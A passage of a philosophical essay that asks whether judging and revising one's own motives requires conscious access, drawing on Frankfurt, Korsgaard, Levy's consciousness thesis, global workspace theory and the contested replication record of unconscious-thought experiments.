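# Unconscious Deliberation and Goal Pursuit as Evidence on Reflective Agency

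## Reflective agency, conscious access and the question that joins them

Reflective agency is the capacity to evaluate one's own motives and to keep, reject or change them as a result. Some philosophers think it is the main difference between persons and other creatures that act on their wants. For several decades, psychologists have reported experiments in which people seem to weigh options or pursue goals without knowing it, though other psychologists have failed to replicate some of the best-known findings. Together, the two literatures raise the question of whether a person can judge and change a motive that is not consciously available to her. The answer affects how far people are answerable for motives they never noticed, and whether a system that cannot report most of its reasoning, such as a language model, could be a reflective agent.

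An ordinary example helps to define the terms. A researcher is reviewing a rival's paper. Two pages into her objections, she notices how harsh they sound, remembers that the rival recently won a grant she had wanted, and recognises that much of the harshness comes from envy. She decides that envy is no reason to recommend rejection, so she deletes the unfair paragraphs and judges the paper on its merits.

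The episode has four steps. The rival's name activated a motive, the wish to see him fail. The reviewer pursued it by piling up objections, evaluated it when she asked whether it gave her any reason to be harsh, and revised it when she stopped letting it shape the review. Only evaluating and revising are reflective. Activating and pursuing a motive require no opinion about it, and a dog does both when it smells food and trots to its bowl. Even if the reviewer had spent an hour working out which objections would do the most damage, she would only have been pursuing her motive. A change of motive counts as revision only if it comes from judging the motive, so she would not have revised hers if her envy had simply worn off over lunch.

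### Two accounts of reflection

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or lack some desire. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients, but who does not want the craving to make him take it. Frankfurt thinks that being a person requires second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire be the one that moves one to act. His unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to win. Another addict, the wanton, has the same cravings and perhaps the same conflict, but does not care which desire wins. The wanton may reason very well about how to get the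 drug, but he never considers whether he wants the desire for it to move him. In these terms, the reviewer formed a second-order volition that something other than envy should move her.

Christine Korsgaard gives the evaluation a larger role. In her Tanner Lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, she describes a person who feels a powerful impulse to act, steps back to look at it, and asks whether it is really a reason to act. On her account, a desire becomes a reason only if the person endorses it on reflection. In one of her examples, a lawyer discovers that a dead client made a later will, leaving a worthless nephew the money that an earlier will gave to medical research. The lawyer could suppress the new will, but she knows that she would disapprove of herself if she did. She believes that this disapproval comes from the bad effects that unjust acts usually have, and that this one would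 have none of them, so she begins to doubt that her disapproval is a reason. Her evaluation depends on a belief about where the motive came from, as the reviewer's did.

How much of this must the agent be aware of? Frankfurt allows that desires may be unconscious, including, he adds in a footnote, second-order desires. He also warns against reading too much into the struggling addict, because the conformity of a person's will to her higher-order volitions may be "far more thoughtless and spontaneous" than the addict's struggle. Some people who want to be kind are moved by kindness without forethought. That remark concerns people whose motives already match what they want them to be, not people who find a bad motive and drop it without awareness. Elsewhere, Frankfurt ties second-order volitions to the rational capacities that let a person become critically aware of her own will. Korsgaard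 writes of attention and of bringing an impulse into view, which suggests that the motive, at least, must be conscious while the person evaluates it. Yet she denies that minds are transparent to themselves. She attributes to all human beings a mental structure that makes thoughtfulness possible, though a person may leave it unused for long stretches.

### Felt experience, access and the global workspace

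The word "conscious" covers two properties that the philosopher Ned Block distinguished in 1995. A state has phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with the sting of envy or the look of red. A state has access consciousness if its content is available for reasoning, report and the control of action, whether or not the person feels anything. Block's word for this availability was "poised". Stoljar explains in *In Praise of Poise* that, for Block, being poised to do something is a way of being disposed to do it, so the content need not be in use. The reviewer's envy is access-conscious once she can reason from it, correct for it and admit to it, even if she does none of these things.

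Philosophers dispute whether either property ever occurs without the other. *Cognitive access and cognitive phenomenology* (Sebastián, 2016) reviews the evidence, including experiments in which people briefly see a grid of letters and then get a cue indicating which part to report. Block infers from the results that people experience more than they can report. His critics reply that people may experience only an indefinite grid until the cue directs them to particular letters. The reviewer's case does not depend on who is right, because evaluating a motive means bringing reasons to bear on it, which depends on access. If she felt a pang but could not identify it as envy, she would have very little to evaluate.

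Sebastián describes global workspace theory as the most widely accepted theory of access. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, credit the starting idea to the psychologist Bernard Baars, who published it in 1988. On this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes, such as those for vision, language and movement, which run fast, in parallel and largely cut off from one another. A workspace of limited capacity connects them. When one representation wins the competition for the workspace, the brain sustains it and broadcasts it to all the specialised processes at once, so it can be used for speech, memory, planning and action. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the theory, locate the workspace in neurons with long-range connections, which are densest in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex.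 They expect a sudden "ignition" there, in which activity becomes sustained and widespread about a quarter of a second after a stimulus crosses the threshold of awareness, whereas the activity evoked by an unseen stimulus stays local and dies away.

The theory has rivals, such as integrated information theory and the higher-order theories. Mudrik and colleagues (2025) also cite a finding that is awkward for the whole field, that one can predict which theory an experiment will support from its methods alone, without knowing its result. However, a philosopher can accept the workspace as an account of conscious access while denying that it explains felt experience, and Sebastián reasons on that basis.

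Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017), in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, divide conscious processing into two functions, global availability and self-monitoring. A content is globally available once it is in the workspace, so a driver who is conscious of the fuel light can talk about it, remember it and act on it. In self-monitoring, a system obtains information about its own processing, as when people sense that they have just made an error or know that they do not know something. They argue that each function can occur without the other. A person can report a content while misjudging how reliable it is, and self-monitoring can run without the person being able to report it.

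This matters because evaluating a motive looks like a kind of self-monitoring, and if self-monitoring can happen without global availability, perhaps some evaluation of motives can too. One experiment that Dehaene and colleagues describe points the other way. Researchers showed people faint moving dots in one eye and kept them from awareness by showing more salient moving dots to the other. The hidden dots helped people judge the direction of a later display that moved the same way, and helped more when their motion was more coherent, but they had no effect on people's confidence in those judgements. So the hidden information reached the decision but not the person's assessment of it. Rating one's confidence about dots is very different from evaluating a motive such as envy, though, and it would be rash to think that either the general argument or this experiment settles much about motives.

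### What people can report, and what they can be unaware of

Access depends on what a person could say, whether or not she says it. If the reviewer admits her envy in writing to the editor, the envy is reported. If she keeps quiet but could name it when asked, it is reportable but unreported. If she could not name it even after an honest effort to answer, it is unreportable. Dehaene and Naccache describe an internal act of self-report that need not lead to any outward behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic used a similar standard to look for a workspace inside a language model, considering what the model is disposed to say even if it does not say it. Experimenters who ask late, vaguely or not at all can therefore mistake a reportable state for an unreportable one.

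One complication is that a person might not be thinking of a motive at the moment but could become aware of it if asked the right question. Stored knowledge is like this. Sebastián observes that he always believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain, though the belief rarely comes to mind.

People can also be unaware of several different things, including the stimulus itself. They process the written word "four" more efficiently after the digit 4 has appeared on the screen, even when they do not notice the digit and cannot reliably identify it. People can also notice a stimulus but miss its influence. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Automatic Versus Controlled Processing* gives the example of someone who clearly sees another person's body language and copies it without realizing it. Stereotypes can work in the same way. Bargh, Chen and Burrows, reviewing earlier research, wrote that the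 mere presence of physical features associated with a group is enough to activate a stereotype of that group.

A person may also be unaware of an active goal. Papies and Aarts, in *Automatic self-regulation*, define a goal as the representation of an outcome or behaviour, coupled with a signal of positive feeling that marks it as worth attaining. They argue that such a goal can guide behaviour while the person is unaware of what triggered it and how it is working, though they acknowledge that critics have questioned how robust some of the findings are. In Woodward's *The Role of Consciousness in Free Action*, a driver sets out for the grocery store at the weekend, lets his mind drift, and finds that he has taken his weekday route to work. This may be an everyday example of an unconscious goal, but it is hard to tell, because habit alone could have produced the same behaviour.

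A mental process can also be unconscious. Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, treats a process as a transition from an input to an output, and counts it as unconscious if the person is unaware of the input, the output or the transition. By this standard, the reviewer might know that she had read the rival's paper and that she thought it poor, but still be unconscious of the process because she could not tell how she had got from the reading to the opinion.

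Psychologists call a process "automatic" if it has one or more of four features: the person is unaware of it, did not intend it, spends little effort on it, or finds it hard to stop. Moors, who adds speed to the list, argues that these features need not occur together, and everyday cases support her. A compulsive thought is hard to stop, but the person is conscious of it. A practised typist spends almost no effort on individual keys, but she intends to write the sentence and can stop partway through. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) object to sorting mental processes into two types, one conscious and intentional, the other unconscious and unintentional, because they find no empirical support for the division. Of the four features, only unawareness bears directly on access, so showing that people pursue a goal without effort, or without having chosen it, does not show that they are unaware of it.

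### Effect size and publication bias

Experimenters usually look for an unnoticed influence by comparing two groups, for instance people who have and people who have not read certain words. The effect size, written d or g, is the difference between the two group averages, measured in standard deviations:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread, and g is d with a small correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.5, the average member of the higher group scores above about 69% of the lower group.

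Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones, and it inflates the average effect in published studies. The inflation can be large when samples are small. With 20 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant by the conventional test only if d is about 0.64 or more. If journals publish only significant results in the predicted direction, the published average will exceed 0.64 even if the true effect is zero. A single large replication can therefore deserve more weight than dozens of small positive studies if the researchers committed to publishing whatever they found.

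### The access requirement

The access requirement is the claim that evaluating and revising one's motives requires access consciousness. A common view of therapy rests on a similar idea. P. F. Strawson wrote in *Freedom and Resentment* that when people speak of psychoanalysis as restoring a patient's freedom, they mean that it makes behaviour intelligible in terms of conscious purposes, where before only unconscious ones would explain it. The philosopher Neil Levy has defended a similar requirement, arguing that only globally available states can interact with the whole range of an agent's values.

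Such a claim can be more or less demanding. Woodward distinguishes three ways free action might depend on consciousness: conscious episodes might be part of the action, conscious states might only need to cause it, or the dependence might be counterfactual and less direct still. The access requirement likewise has a process version, a content version and a capacity version. All of these are claims of necessity. As Moors points out, one case in which the supposed effect occurs without the supposed condition is enough to refute such a claim. Cases in which both are absent can never prove it.

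On the process version, the steps of the evaluation must be consciously accessible. The reviewer would have to be able to follow how she got from "I envy him" to "that is no reason to reject the paper". Evidence against this version would be a person who is aware of the motive and the reasons, revises the motive as the reasons warrant, and cannot report how she reached her verdict. People often seem to reach verdicts without being aware of the steps, so this version is the most vulnerable of the three.

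The content version requires conscious access to the motive and the reasons bearing on it, but not to the steps of the deliberation. A verdict that pops into the reviewer's head is compatible with this version if she knows that the verdict concerns her envy and knows the reasons against acting on it. A counterexample would be someone who drops a motive because it is bad but cannot report the motive or the reasons against it, even when prompted and asked directly. It would be hard to show that the motive was dropped because it was bad. Experimenters would have to show that the change depended on how good the reasons were, and rule out that the motive merely faded or that a stronger one displaced it.

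An isolated case of that sort would not refute the capacity version, which allows a given evaluation to happen without conscious access as long as the agent can bring her motives into access when needed. Refuting it would require an agent that reliably evaluates and revises its motives but cannot bring any of them into access. Such an agent would also refute the process and content versions, since all its evaluations would happen without access. Experiments on human adults are unlikely to reveal one, because adults can report at least some of their motives.

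Habits can satisfy the access requirement even when they look like counterexamples to it. Woodward describes a driver who wants to stop reaching for his phone whenever it vibrates, and who trains himself to squeeze the steering wheel instead, until he does so even when his attention is elsewhere. The squeeze expresses his judgement about the impulse to check the phone. He made that judgement earlier, with full access to the impulse and to the reasons against it, and the habit only carries it out. Even the process version permits that. To count against the access requirement, an experiment has to show people making the judgement without access, which is much harder than showing them act on one they have already made.

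## The argument that judging one's motives requires global access

The most developed argument for a requirement of this kind is about blame. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy defends what he calls the consciousness thesis, that a person is responsible for an action only if she is conscious of the facts that make it good or bad. The thesis does not require her to be aware of everything that moves her, since nobody could meet that standard. The relevant facts are the facts as she believes them to be, even if she is wrong. A man who takes a bag he believes belongs to a poor widow can deserve blame even if she is rich and had thrown it away.

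The thesis states only a necessary condition. Gregg Caruso explains in his *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2015) that Levy thinks luck prevents anyone from ever being truly responsible, but hopes the thesis will at least reduce how often people blame each other unjustly.

Levy's concern also differs from a better-known worry about timing. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet reported that brain activity preparing a hand movement began about 350 milliseconds before people were aware of intending to move, and many readers concluded that conscious intentions come too late to matter. Levy asks whether conscious deliberation affects what people do, which it could do without starting each movement. Shepherd and Levy (2020), in *Consciousness and Morality*, point out that even a spontaneous act, such as rushing to push a child out of the way of a car, usually takes much longer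 than 350 milliseconds. Reflection is slower still, as with the envious reviewer, who had written two pages before she began to doubt them.

Levy takes his account of consciousness from global workspace theory and reaches responsibility from it by two routes. Some philosophers hold that people are responsible for actions that express who they are, and Levy replies that an action expresses a person's outlook only if she has been able to assess it from that outlook. Others hold that people are responsible for what they control, and he replies that nobody can control the moral significance of an act without being able to respond to the facts that give it that significance. Adapted to motives, the argument runs as follows:

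1. Only contents that the workspace broadcasts can interact with the full range of an agent's beliefs, values and commitments.
2. An agent evaluates a motive only if the motive interacts with that range.
3. So an agent does not evaluate a motive that the workspace does not broadcast.

Premise 1 is Levy's own claim about how minds work. Premise 2 is a claim about what it is to evaluate a motive. It does not follow from Levy's thesis about responsibility, so it needs a separate defence.

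### Personal availability

Levy uses "consciousness" to mean that information is "personally available" to the agent. This requires that she can retrieve the information easily and effortlessly for use in reasoning, and that it is "online", meaning that it is guiding her behaviour. Information is easy to retrieve if a wide range of ordinary cues would bring it to mind, but not if only a leading question would.

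Neither condition is enough alone. People sometimes discover what they think by noticing what they are inclined to say. If an attitude starts to guide them only after that discovery, it was not personally available before. Some information also guides behaviour even though the person cannot reason with it, as when a sleepwalker steers around the furniture.

The reviewer's envy was online from her first harsh sentence. Whether it was also personally available depends on what it would have taken to bring it to mind. It was available all along if the tone of her own sentences was enough, but not if she needed a friend to ask whether she was jealous. Levy's standard is therefore stricter than reportability, since in the second case she could still have answered her friend truthfully.

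Block's access consciousness is similar to Levy's notion of consciousness, but Block includes availability to many mental systems in his definition. Levy treats it as an empirical question whether personally available information reaches many systems. He answers that it does, and concludes that the two notions pick out the same states in practice. This seems too quick, because Block requires only that a content be poised for use, whereas Levy requires it to be in use. *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness* (Hatcher 2022) discusses someone who sees and notices an orchid but doesn't act on that information. She has access to the orchid in Block's sense, yet Levy's definition implies that she is not conscious of it. This is a minor problem for Levy, since he concedes that his terminology is stipulative.

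Hatcher's version of the bag thief is a harder case. The thief, Zac, consciously believes that the bag belongs to a poor woman, but this belief does not move him to take it and, if anything, holds him back. He takes it because of an unconscious desire to impress his dead father, who admired bold action. Hatcher thinks that Zac could still deserve blame, although he is not conscious of any of the considerations on which he acts.

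If that is right, people can be responsible for an act without being able to evaluate the motive behind it. Hatcher also credits Philip Robichaud, who contributed to a 2015 symposium on Levy's book, with an earlier version of the related point that someone can consciously believe something about the world without being conscious that he believes it. Zac, for example, can think about the poor woman without thinking about his own mind. Judging a motive requires more self-knowledge than that, because the agent has to recognise that the motive is moving her.

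Levy argues that responsibility cannot require phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. He imagines zombies, beings that function exactly as people do but feel nothing, and argues that they could deliberate and control themselves as well as anyone. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, replies that this begs the question against anyone who follows Strawson in placing emotions such as resentment and gratitude at the centre of moral life, since zombies have no such feelings. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, is closer to Levy, arguing that a being could act, possess moral concepts and respond to moral reasons without phenomenal consciousness. Madva's objection is mostly about who can properly blame and be blamed. It does not undermine the argument about motives, because a zombie reviewer could still work out that rivalry lay behind her objections and delete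 them.

### Sleepwalkers and action scripts

Early on 24 May 1987, a Canadian named Kenneth Parks got up from the couch, put on his shoes and jacket, and drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home. He choked his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death, and later arrived at a police station with cuts on his hands. His defence was that he had been sleepwalking. He and many of his relatives had a history of sleepwalking, and two overnight recordings showed that his sleep was abnormal. His memory of the night was fragmentary. The trial court acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal.

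The other sleeper Levy discusses did no harm. She had taken zolpidem for insomnia, and she got out of bed, walked to the next room and logged on to her email. In six minutes she sent three messages inviting friends to dinner and drinks the next day. She remembered nothing about it afterwards.

Levy suggests that people can do such complicated things with so little awareness because they follow action scripts. A script is a set of representations of movements, typically a chain in which each movement triggers the next. Once a suitable stimulus sets it off, it runs to completion. Drivers acquire one when they learn to change gear in a manual car. Learning a script seems to require consciousness, even if running it does not. Shepherd and Levy cite evidence that a skill engages large areas of the cortex while it is being learned and much smaller areas once it is well practised.

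Scripts respond to the world to some extent, so Parks could follow the streets and steer round bends. Levy calls them inflexible because they can use only the kinds of information that the person's past learning has built into them. Other information has no effect, even if the person would immediately see that it mattered if she were aware of it. Parks had no script that would make him stop the attack when his mother-in-law begged him to. Levy holds that almost any cue, from outside or from a person's own thoughts, can change what she is doing, but only if she is conscious.

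This is also why Levy denies that Parks was in control. He borrows a standard from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that an agent has the control over an action that responsibility requires only if what produces the action is receptive to reasons, including moral ones, in an understandable pattern. Levy grants that some reason, in some imaginable scenario, might have made Parks act differently, but he denies that this amounts to a pattern.

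Other philosophers draw the opposite lesson, that if a man can drive across town while asleep, control may not need consciousness at all. *Control* (2010), from the National Humanities Center, gives an account that leaves open whether the processes behind control are conscious, and presents this as a strength because so much of mental life is automatic. Shepherd and Levy answer that a sleeping driver relies on skills he acquired while conscious. He may bear some indirect responsibility for what those skills lead him to do, but they don't help him with anything new.

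That is a fair reply about driving, but sleepwalking is still poor evidence about motives in people who are awake. Parks was missing much more than the broadcast of one motive. He lacked creature consciousness (roughly, being awake), or had it only in a very degraded form, and this may have impaired much besides the workspace. His failure to respond to his mother-in-law's pleas therefore does not show whether an unnoticed motive can interact with a person's values when their other faculties are working normally. The memory evidence is also weaker than it looks, because someone who remembers nothing of an episode may have been aware during it but formed no lasting memory.

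The emailer is also hard to explain with action scripts. Typing and pressing "send" are practised movements, but the email also involved choosing the friends, the day and the occasion, which a chain of movements does not obviously explain. Levy could answer that the emailer had probably invited people to dinner many times, and that nothing suggests she could have adjusted the plan if a friend had raised a difficulty.

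### The police-chief experiment

Levy's better evidence comes from people who were awake. In 2005 Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked participants to rate a man and a woman as candidates for police chief. One candidate was streetwise but lacked formal education, and the other was well educated but not streetwise. The streetwise candidate was the man for some participants and the woman for others. Participants in both conditions rated the man as significantly better qualified. They also rated street experience as more important to the job when the man had it, and education as more important when he had that.

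On Levy's reading, a confabulated criterion reached the workspace, such as the idea that a police chief must know the streets. The participants could compare this idea with everything they believed about policing, and they accepted it because it is plausible. The preference for a man, which had produced the criterion, stayed outside the workspace, so they could not discover that this preference conflicted with their belief in fair hiring. Levy assumes that they had such a belief and would have reconsidered if they had recognised the bias. He does not mean to excuse anyone who consciously favours men.

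Suppose the reviewer had never noticed her envy and had instead convinced herself that her rival's sample was too small. She might have spent a whole afternoon carefully weighing that objection, and the envy would still have shaped the review, because it was not among the things she was deliberating about.

The experiment has limits as evidence for premise 1. The bias appears only when the groups are compared, so any given participant may have sincerely valued street experience. The ratings also do not establish that participants were unaware of the preference, though that is a natural interpretation. Even if it is correct, we should also expect a bias like this to escape correction if unconscious evaluation exists but often fails, as conscious evaluation does. Levy needs the stronger claim that such biases cannot be checked against the full range of a person's values until the workspace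 broadcasts the biases.

Access can also be partial. Hatcher imagines Frankie, who brings a black colleague his favourite drink out of kindness but has an implicit bias that associates black men with violence. She feels an urge she cannot explain to show certain signs of discomfort and suppresses it, while showing other signs she knows nothing about. Her wish to be kind can restrain only the behaviour she has some inkling of. She has not evaluated the bias, since she does not know she has it, but she has judged and blocked one of its effects.

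Timmerman and Clancy (2015), in a review of Levy's book, object that many attitudes outside the workspace can enter it. They suggest that if a participant had cared enough about equality, he would have brought his sexist attitude to mind and changed it. His failure to do so may mean that his other attitudes implicitly approve of it, and the potential for broadcast may then be enough for responsibility.

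This has some appeal as an argument about blame, since people often do avoid looking at what they would rather not change. It is weaker as an argument about evaluation. Leaving an attitude alone counts as approving of it only if something in the participant registered the attitude and let it remain. But that would already be an evaluation without access, which is what is in dispute. If nothing in him registered the attitude, his failure to bring it to mind shows only that he did not look for it.

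### How much interaction evaluation needs

Premise 2 is too strong. Nobody compares a motive with everything she believes and values, however conscious of it she is. To evaluate her motive, the reviewer needed little more than the beliefs that she was envious and that rivals deserve a fair hearing. If such a narrow comparison counts as evaluation, evaluation does not require interaction with the full range of a person's beliefs and values, and a defender of the argument has to specify how much interaction it does require. A lower threshold makes it more likely that some unconscious process meets it.

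Chandra Sripada raised a related objection in the symposium. As Hatcher reports it, Sripada argues that people have enough "motivational modules" to exercise control without integrating everything in one place. If one module responded to suffering, say, and another to unfairness, a person's behaviour might respond to a good range of moral reasons even though no single process brought them together.

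This is a serious challenge to Levy's claim about control, but a less serious one to the claim about motives. Suppose sympathy for the rival had overpowered the reviewer's envy before she noticed either. She would have written a kinder review, and perhaps she would deserve credit for it, but she would not have judged her envy to be a bad reason.

Mudrik and colleagues challenge the other side of Levy's case. According to Hatcher, they argued in 2011 that unconscious processes can also integrate information, which would mean that consciousness is not the only way to bring contents together. Premise 1 would face a counterexample if these processes could bring an unnoticed motive together with a distant commitment, but not if they only combined two features of a picture, since that relates neither feature to anything the person values.

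Hatcher offers an argument that would hold even if Sripada or Mudrik and colleagues were right. Only persons can be blameworthy, so blame must require some form of control that only persons have. Chimpanzees detect their competitors' motives and respond to them, so responding to reasons cannot be that control. Hatcher argues that persons are distinctive because they can represent a reason in a way that makes it available for reasoning, which is what Hatcher means by being conscious of it. But Hatcher reserves the word "reasoning" for slow, effortful, controlled thought. Someone who believes in unconscious evaluation can accept all this and say that people sometimes judge their motives without reasoning in that sense, which is again a claim that experiments would have to test.

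King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, accept the global workspace theory but deny that responsibility requires consciousness. They observe that people feel guilty about forgetting a friend's birthday, though it is often implausible to trace the fault to an earlier conscious choice, and that people's spontaneous acts can reveal more about them than their careful ones. That seems true, but revealing a motive is different from judging it. An unguarded sneer might reveal the reviewer's envy better than anything in her report, but she would not have evaluated anything by sneering. Some opponents of Levy appeal to such cases, as Nomy Arpaly does with people who act well without reflecting. They are attacking a thesis about praise and blame, so the argument about motives could still hold even if they are right.

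In an earlier paper, King and Carruthers made the bolder claim that people are never conscious of their propositional attitudes, which include beliefs and desires. Levy replied in *A role for consciousness after all* that their evidence need not worry philosophers. If evaluating a desire required direct awareness of it, their claim would mean that nobody ever evaluates one, and a defender of the argument about motives would have reason to worry. The defender should require only that the reviewer have the thought "I am doing this out of envy" in the workspace, however she arrived at it.

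### Caruso's sceptical reply

In *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility* (2015), Caruso accepts the consciousness thesis but argues that it excuses more people than Levy admits. The two agree about sleepwalkers and people with unnoticed biases, but disagree about people who are aware of some circumstance without being aware that it is affecting them.

Levy's example is an experiment in which seminary students, on their way to give a talk, passed a man slumped in a doorway, moaning and coughing. Of those who had been told to hurry, 10% stopped to help, compared with 63% of those under no time pressure. Levy accepts that the hurry influenced them in ways they did not realise, but he thinks they can still be responsible, because they knew what they were doing and could assess it against their values.

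Caruso counters with experiments like those John Doris uses to argue that people have little control over themselves. Bargh, Chen and Burrows gave participants a word puzzle, after which they found the experimenter talking to someone else. Of those whose puzzle contained words about rudeness, 67% interrupted, compared with 38% of a control group and 16% of those who had seen polite words. In another study, people played a financial game more selfishly at a table with a briefcase on it than near a backpack. In a third, Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a food break. Caruso argues that these people assessed confabulated reasons for their behaviour, much as the participants in the police-chief experiment did.

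As a point about blame, this depends on Caruso's guess, which he considers reasonable, that the interrupters did not realise they were being rude. When the experimenters questioned them afterwards, none suspected that the puzzle had influenced them. But they may still have known that they were breaking into a conversation, in which case Levy can hold them responsible for doing so.

Caruso's reply is stronger as a point about motives. The interrupter may be answerable for interrupting, but he could not have asked whether reading rude words was a good reason to interrupt, because he did not know the words were influencing him. If such influences are common, people evaluate far fewer of their motives than they suppose. The evidence for how common they are comes from experiments of a kind that other researchers have sometimes failed to replicate. The parole case also depends on the claim that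 repeated decisions wore down the judges' mental resources until they fell back on refusing, which the pattern of decisions alone does not establish.

### The version the argument supports

If both premises are true, they establish the content version of the access requirement, since only the workspace can bring together the motive and the reasons bearing on it. The content version implies the capacity version, but it doesn't imply the process version, because many of the systems that receive a broadcast operate unconsciously.

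Experiments could refute premise 1 but not premise 2, which concerns what should count as evaluating a motive. To refute premise 1, experimenters would need to find a motive that people cannot report, even when asked directly, but whose influence shifts with a wide range of their values and circumstances, including new ones that no script could already contain. Some psychologists say that nonconscious goals are flexible in roughly this way. Such a finding would defeat the argument without showing that its conclusion is false, since people can adjust how they pursue a goal without judging it.

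## Unconscious thought: the claim that people deliberate while distracted

Levy's first premise would be doubtful if people could weigh many considerations against what they care about without consciously thinking about them. In the 2000s, a group of Dutch psychologists argued that people do this when they "sleep on" a hard decision, and that they often choose better as a result. *Think Different* (Dijksterhuis 2004) calls this process unconscious thought and gives the example of someone who cannot decide between two holiday destinations, stops thinking about them, and a few days later finds herself thinking "It's going to be Tuscany!" She is conscious of this thought, but not of whatever turned her indecision into a preference.

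Psychologists already suspected that a break can help people solve a problem. They usually explained this by saying that people forget a wrong approach during the break and return to the problem afresh. That explanation doesn't require any thinking during the break. Dijksterhuis made the stronger claim that the mind keeps working on the problem.

### Capacity, weighting and rules

Dijksterhuis and Nordgren (2006), in *A Theory of Unconscious Thought*, developed the idea into a theory with six principles. Their capacity principle starts from the observation that people can keep only about seven items in mind at once. They estimate that consciousness handles between 10 and 60 bits of information per second, whereas all mental processes together handle about 11.2 million. They conclude that someone who consciously compares four apartments will consider only some of the features, while unconscious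 thought can take in far more. They warn against taking the figures literally but think the gap would still be enormous even if the larger figure were ten times too high.

The gap shows less than they suppose, because the visual system accounts for about 10 million of the 11.2 million bits, and the brain may be unable to use any of that visual capacity to compare rents and landlords. Dijksterhuis himself made a similar point in 2004, when he noted that some very powerful computers do nothing but sort mail.

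The weighting principle is that unconscious thought naturally gives each feature about the right importance, while conscious thought gives too much to whatever is plausible and easy to put into words. In one experiment that Dijksterhuis and Nordgren describe, people chose one of five posters to take home, either at once, after thinking about the choice for nine minutes, or after spending nine minutes on an unrelated task. A few weeks later, the distracted group was happiest with their posters and wanted twice as much money to part with them as the group that had thought about the choice. In a more direct test, Dijksterhuis asked people how much they cared about neatness, friendliness and other qualities in a roommate, and compared their answers with their ratings of three candidates. The distracted group's ratings fitted their own priorities best, but the differences between the groups were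 not statistically significant.

Dijksterhuis and Nordgren argue that conscious thought is better for some tasks because it can follow rules, whereas unconscious thought can only estimate. Unconscious thought cannot work out 13 × 14, for example. Similarly, a person who has decided to pay no more than €600 a month in rent will treat apartments at €595 and €605 very differently when thinking consciously, but in unconscious thought the two are virtually the same.

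The concession that unconscious thought cannot follow rules matters for reflective agency, though Dijksterhuis and Nordgren do not discuss motives. The envious reviewer applied the principle that envy is no reason to recommend rejection. If that counts as following a rule, she had to do it consciously, even if the theory is entirely correct. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren allow that unconscious thought can conform to a rule without following it, as a falling apple conforms to the law of gravity, but that would not amount to judging a motive.

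### Four cars and forty-eight facts

In the standard task, the experimenter asks people to read about four cars and form an impression of each. Every car has twelve attributes, such as its mileage, and each attribute is either good or bad. The best car has nine good attributes, two cars have six, and the worst has three. People see 48 short statements, one after another. At 2.5 seconds per statement, the pace in the largest study, the presentation takes two minutes.

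The experimenter then tells everyone that they will have to give their opinion of the cars later. One group gets three minutes to think, without seeing the statements again. The other group spends the three minutes on word puzzles. Each person then chooses a car once. Someone who guessed would pick the best car 25% of the time. If the puzzle group picks it more often than the thinking group, psychologists call the difference the unconscious thought advantage.

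Some experiments include a third group that chooses immediately after reading. Without that group, nobody can tell whether distraction improved choices or deliberation worsened them. The scoring is also crude because it only counts good attributes. A buyer who cares only about mileage could sensibly choose a car that the experimenters score as a mistake.

Dijksterhuis began with apartments and roommates in place of cars. His first three experiments gave these results:

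| Experiment | Measure | Chose at once | Deliberated | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 63 students, four apartments | Gap between ratings of the best and worst, on a 10-point scale | 0.47 | 0.44 | 1.23 |
| 2: 94 students, four apartments | Share who chose the best | 36.4% | 47.1% | 59.3% |
| 3: 145 students, three roommates | Gap between ratings of the best and worst, on a 9-point scale | 2.08 | 2.72 | 3.15 |

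The distracted group did best every time, but the evidence that distraction beats deliberation is thin. In the first experiment, the difference between those two groups had a d of about 0.44, too small to be significant with only about 20 people in each group. Dijksterhuis acknowledged in 2004 that the difference was not significant, but two years later Dijksterhuis and Nordgren described it as significant. In the second experiment, the percentages work out to 16 of 27 distracted people and 16 of 34 deliberators choosing correctly, and chance could easily produce that difference. Only the third experiment found a significant advantage over deliberation, and it came almost entirely from the men, who made up about a quarter of the sample. Women averaged 3.00 after deliberating and 3.06 after distraction.

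Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006) made the idea famous with four studies of consumer choice in *On Making the Right Choice*. They concluded that people should think consciously about simple purchases, such as towels and oven mitts, but leave complex ones, such as cars and houses, to unconscious thought. In one study, shoppers who had thought more about a complex purchase tended to be less satisfied with it afterwards. That correlation is weak evidence that thinking made them less satisfied, because a choice between unappealing options can cause both long thought and later regret.

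### The dispute over replication

Other laboratories soon tried the task, and their results conflicted. In 2008, the psychologist Acker pooled 17 experiments. According to *On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015), Acker found a significant advantage for distraction in only five, which had the largest effects and the smallest samples. Publication bias would produce the same pattern.

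In 2011 Strick and colleagues, including Dijksterhuis, published a larger meta-analysis that also covered unpublished data. They found a pooled effect of 0.218, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.130 to 0.307. They also identified moderators, or conditions that change the size of the effect. For instance, the advantage was larger when the statements about each option were grouped together, when pictures accompanied them, and when the distracting task was a word search rather than an anagram. On this view, the effect is real but depends on such conditions, and the failed replications lacked some of them.

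A long list of moderators can make a theory hard to refute, because its defenders can usually find a condition that a failed replication did not meet. But critics could also use this list to design a fair test. Nieuwenstein and colleagues took eight conditions from Strick's analysis and designed an experiment that met them all.

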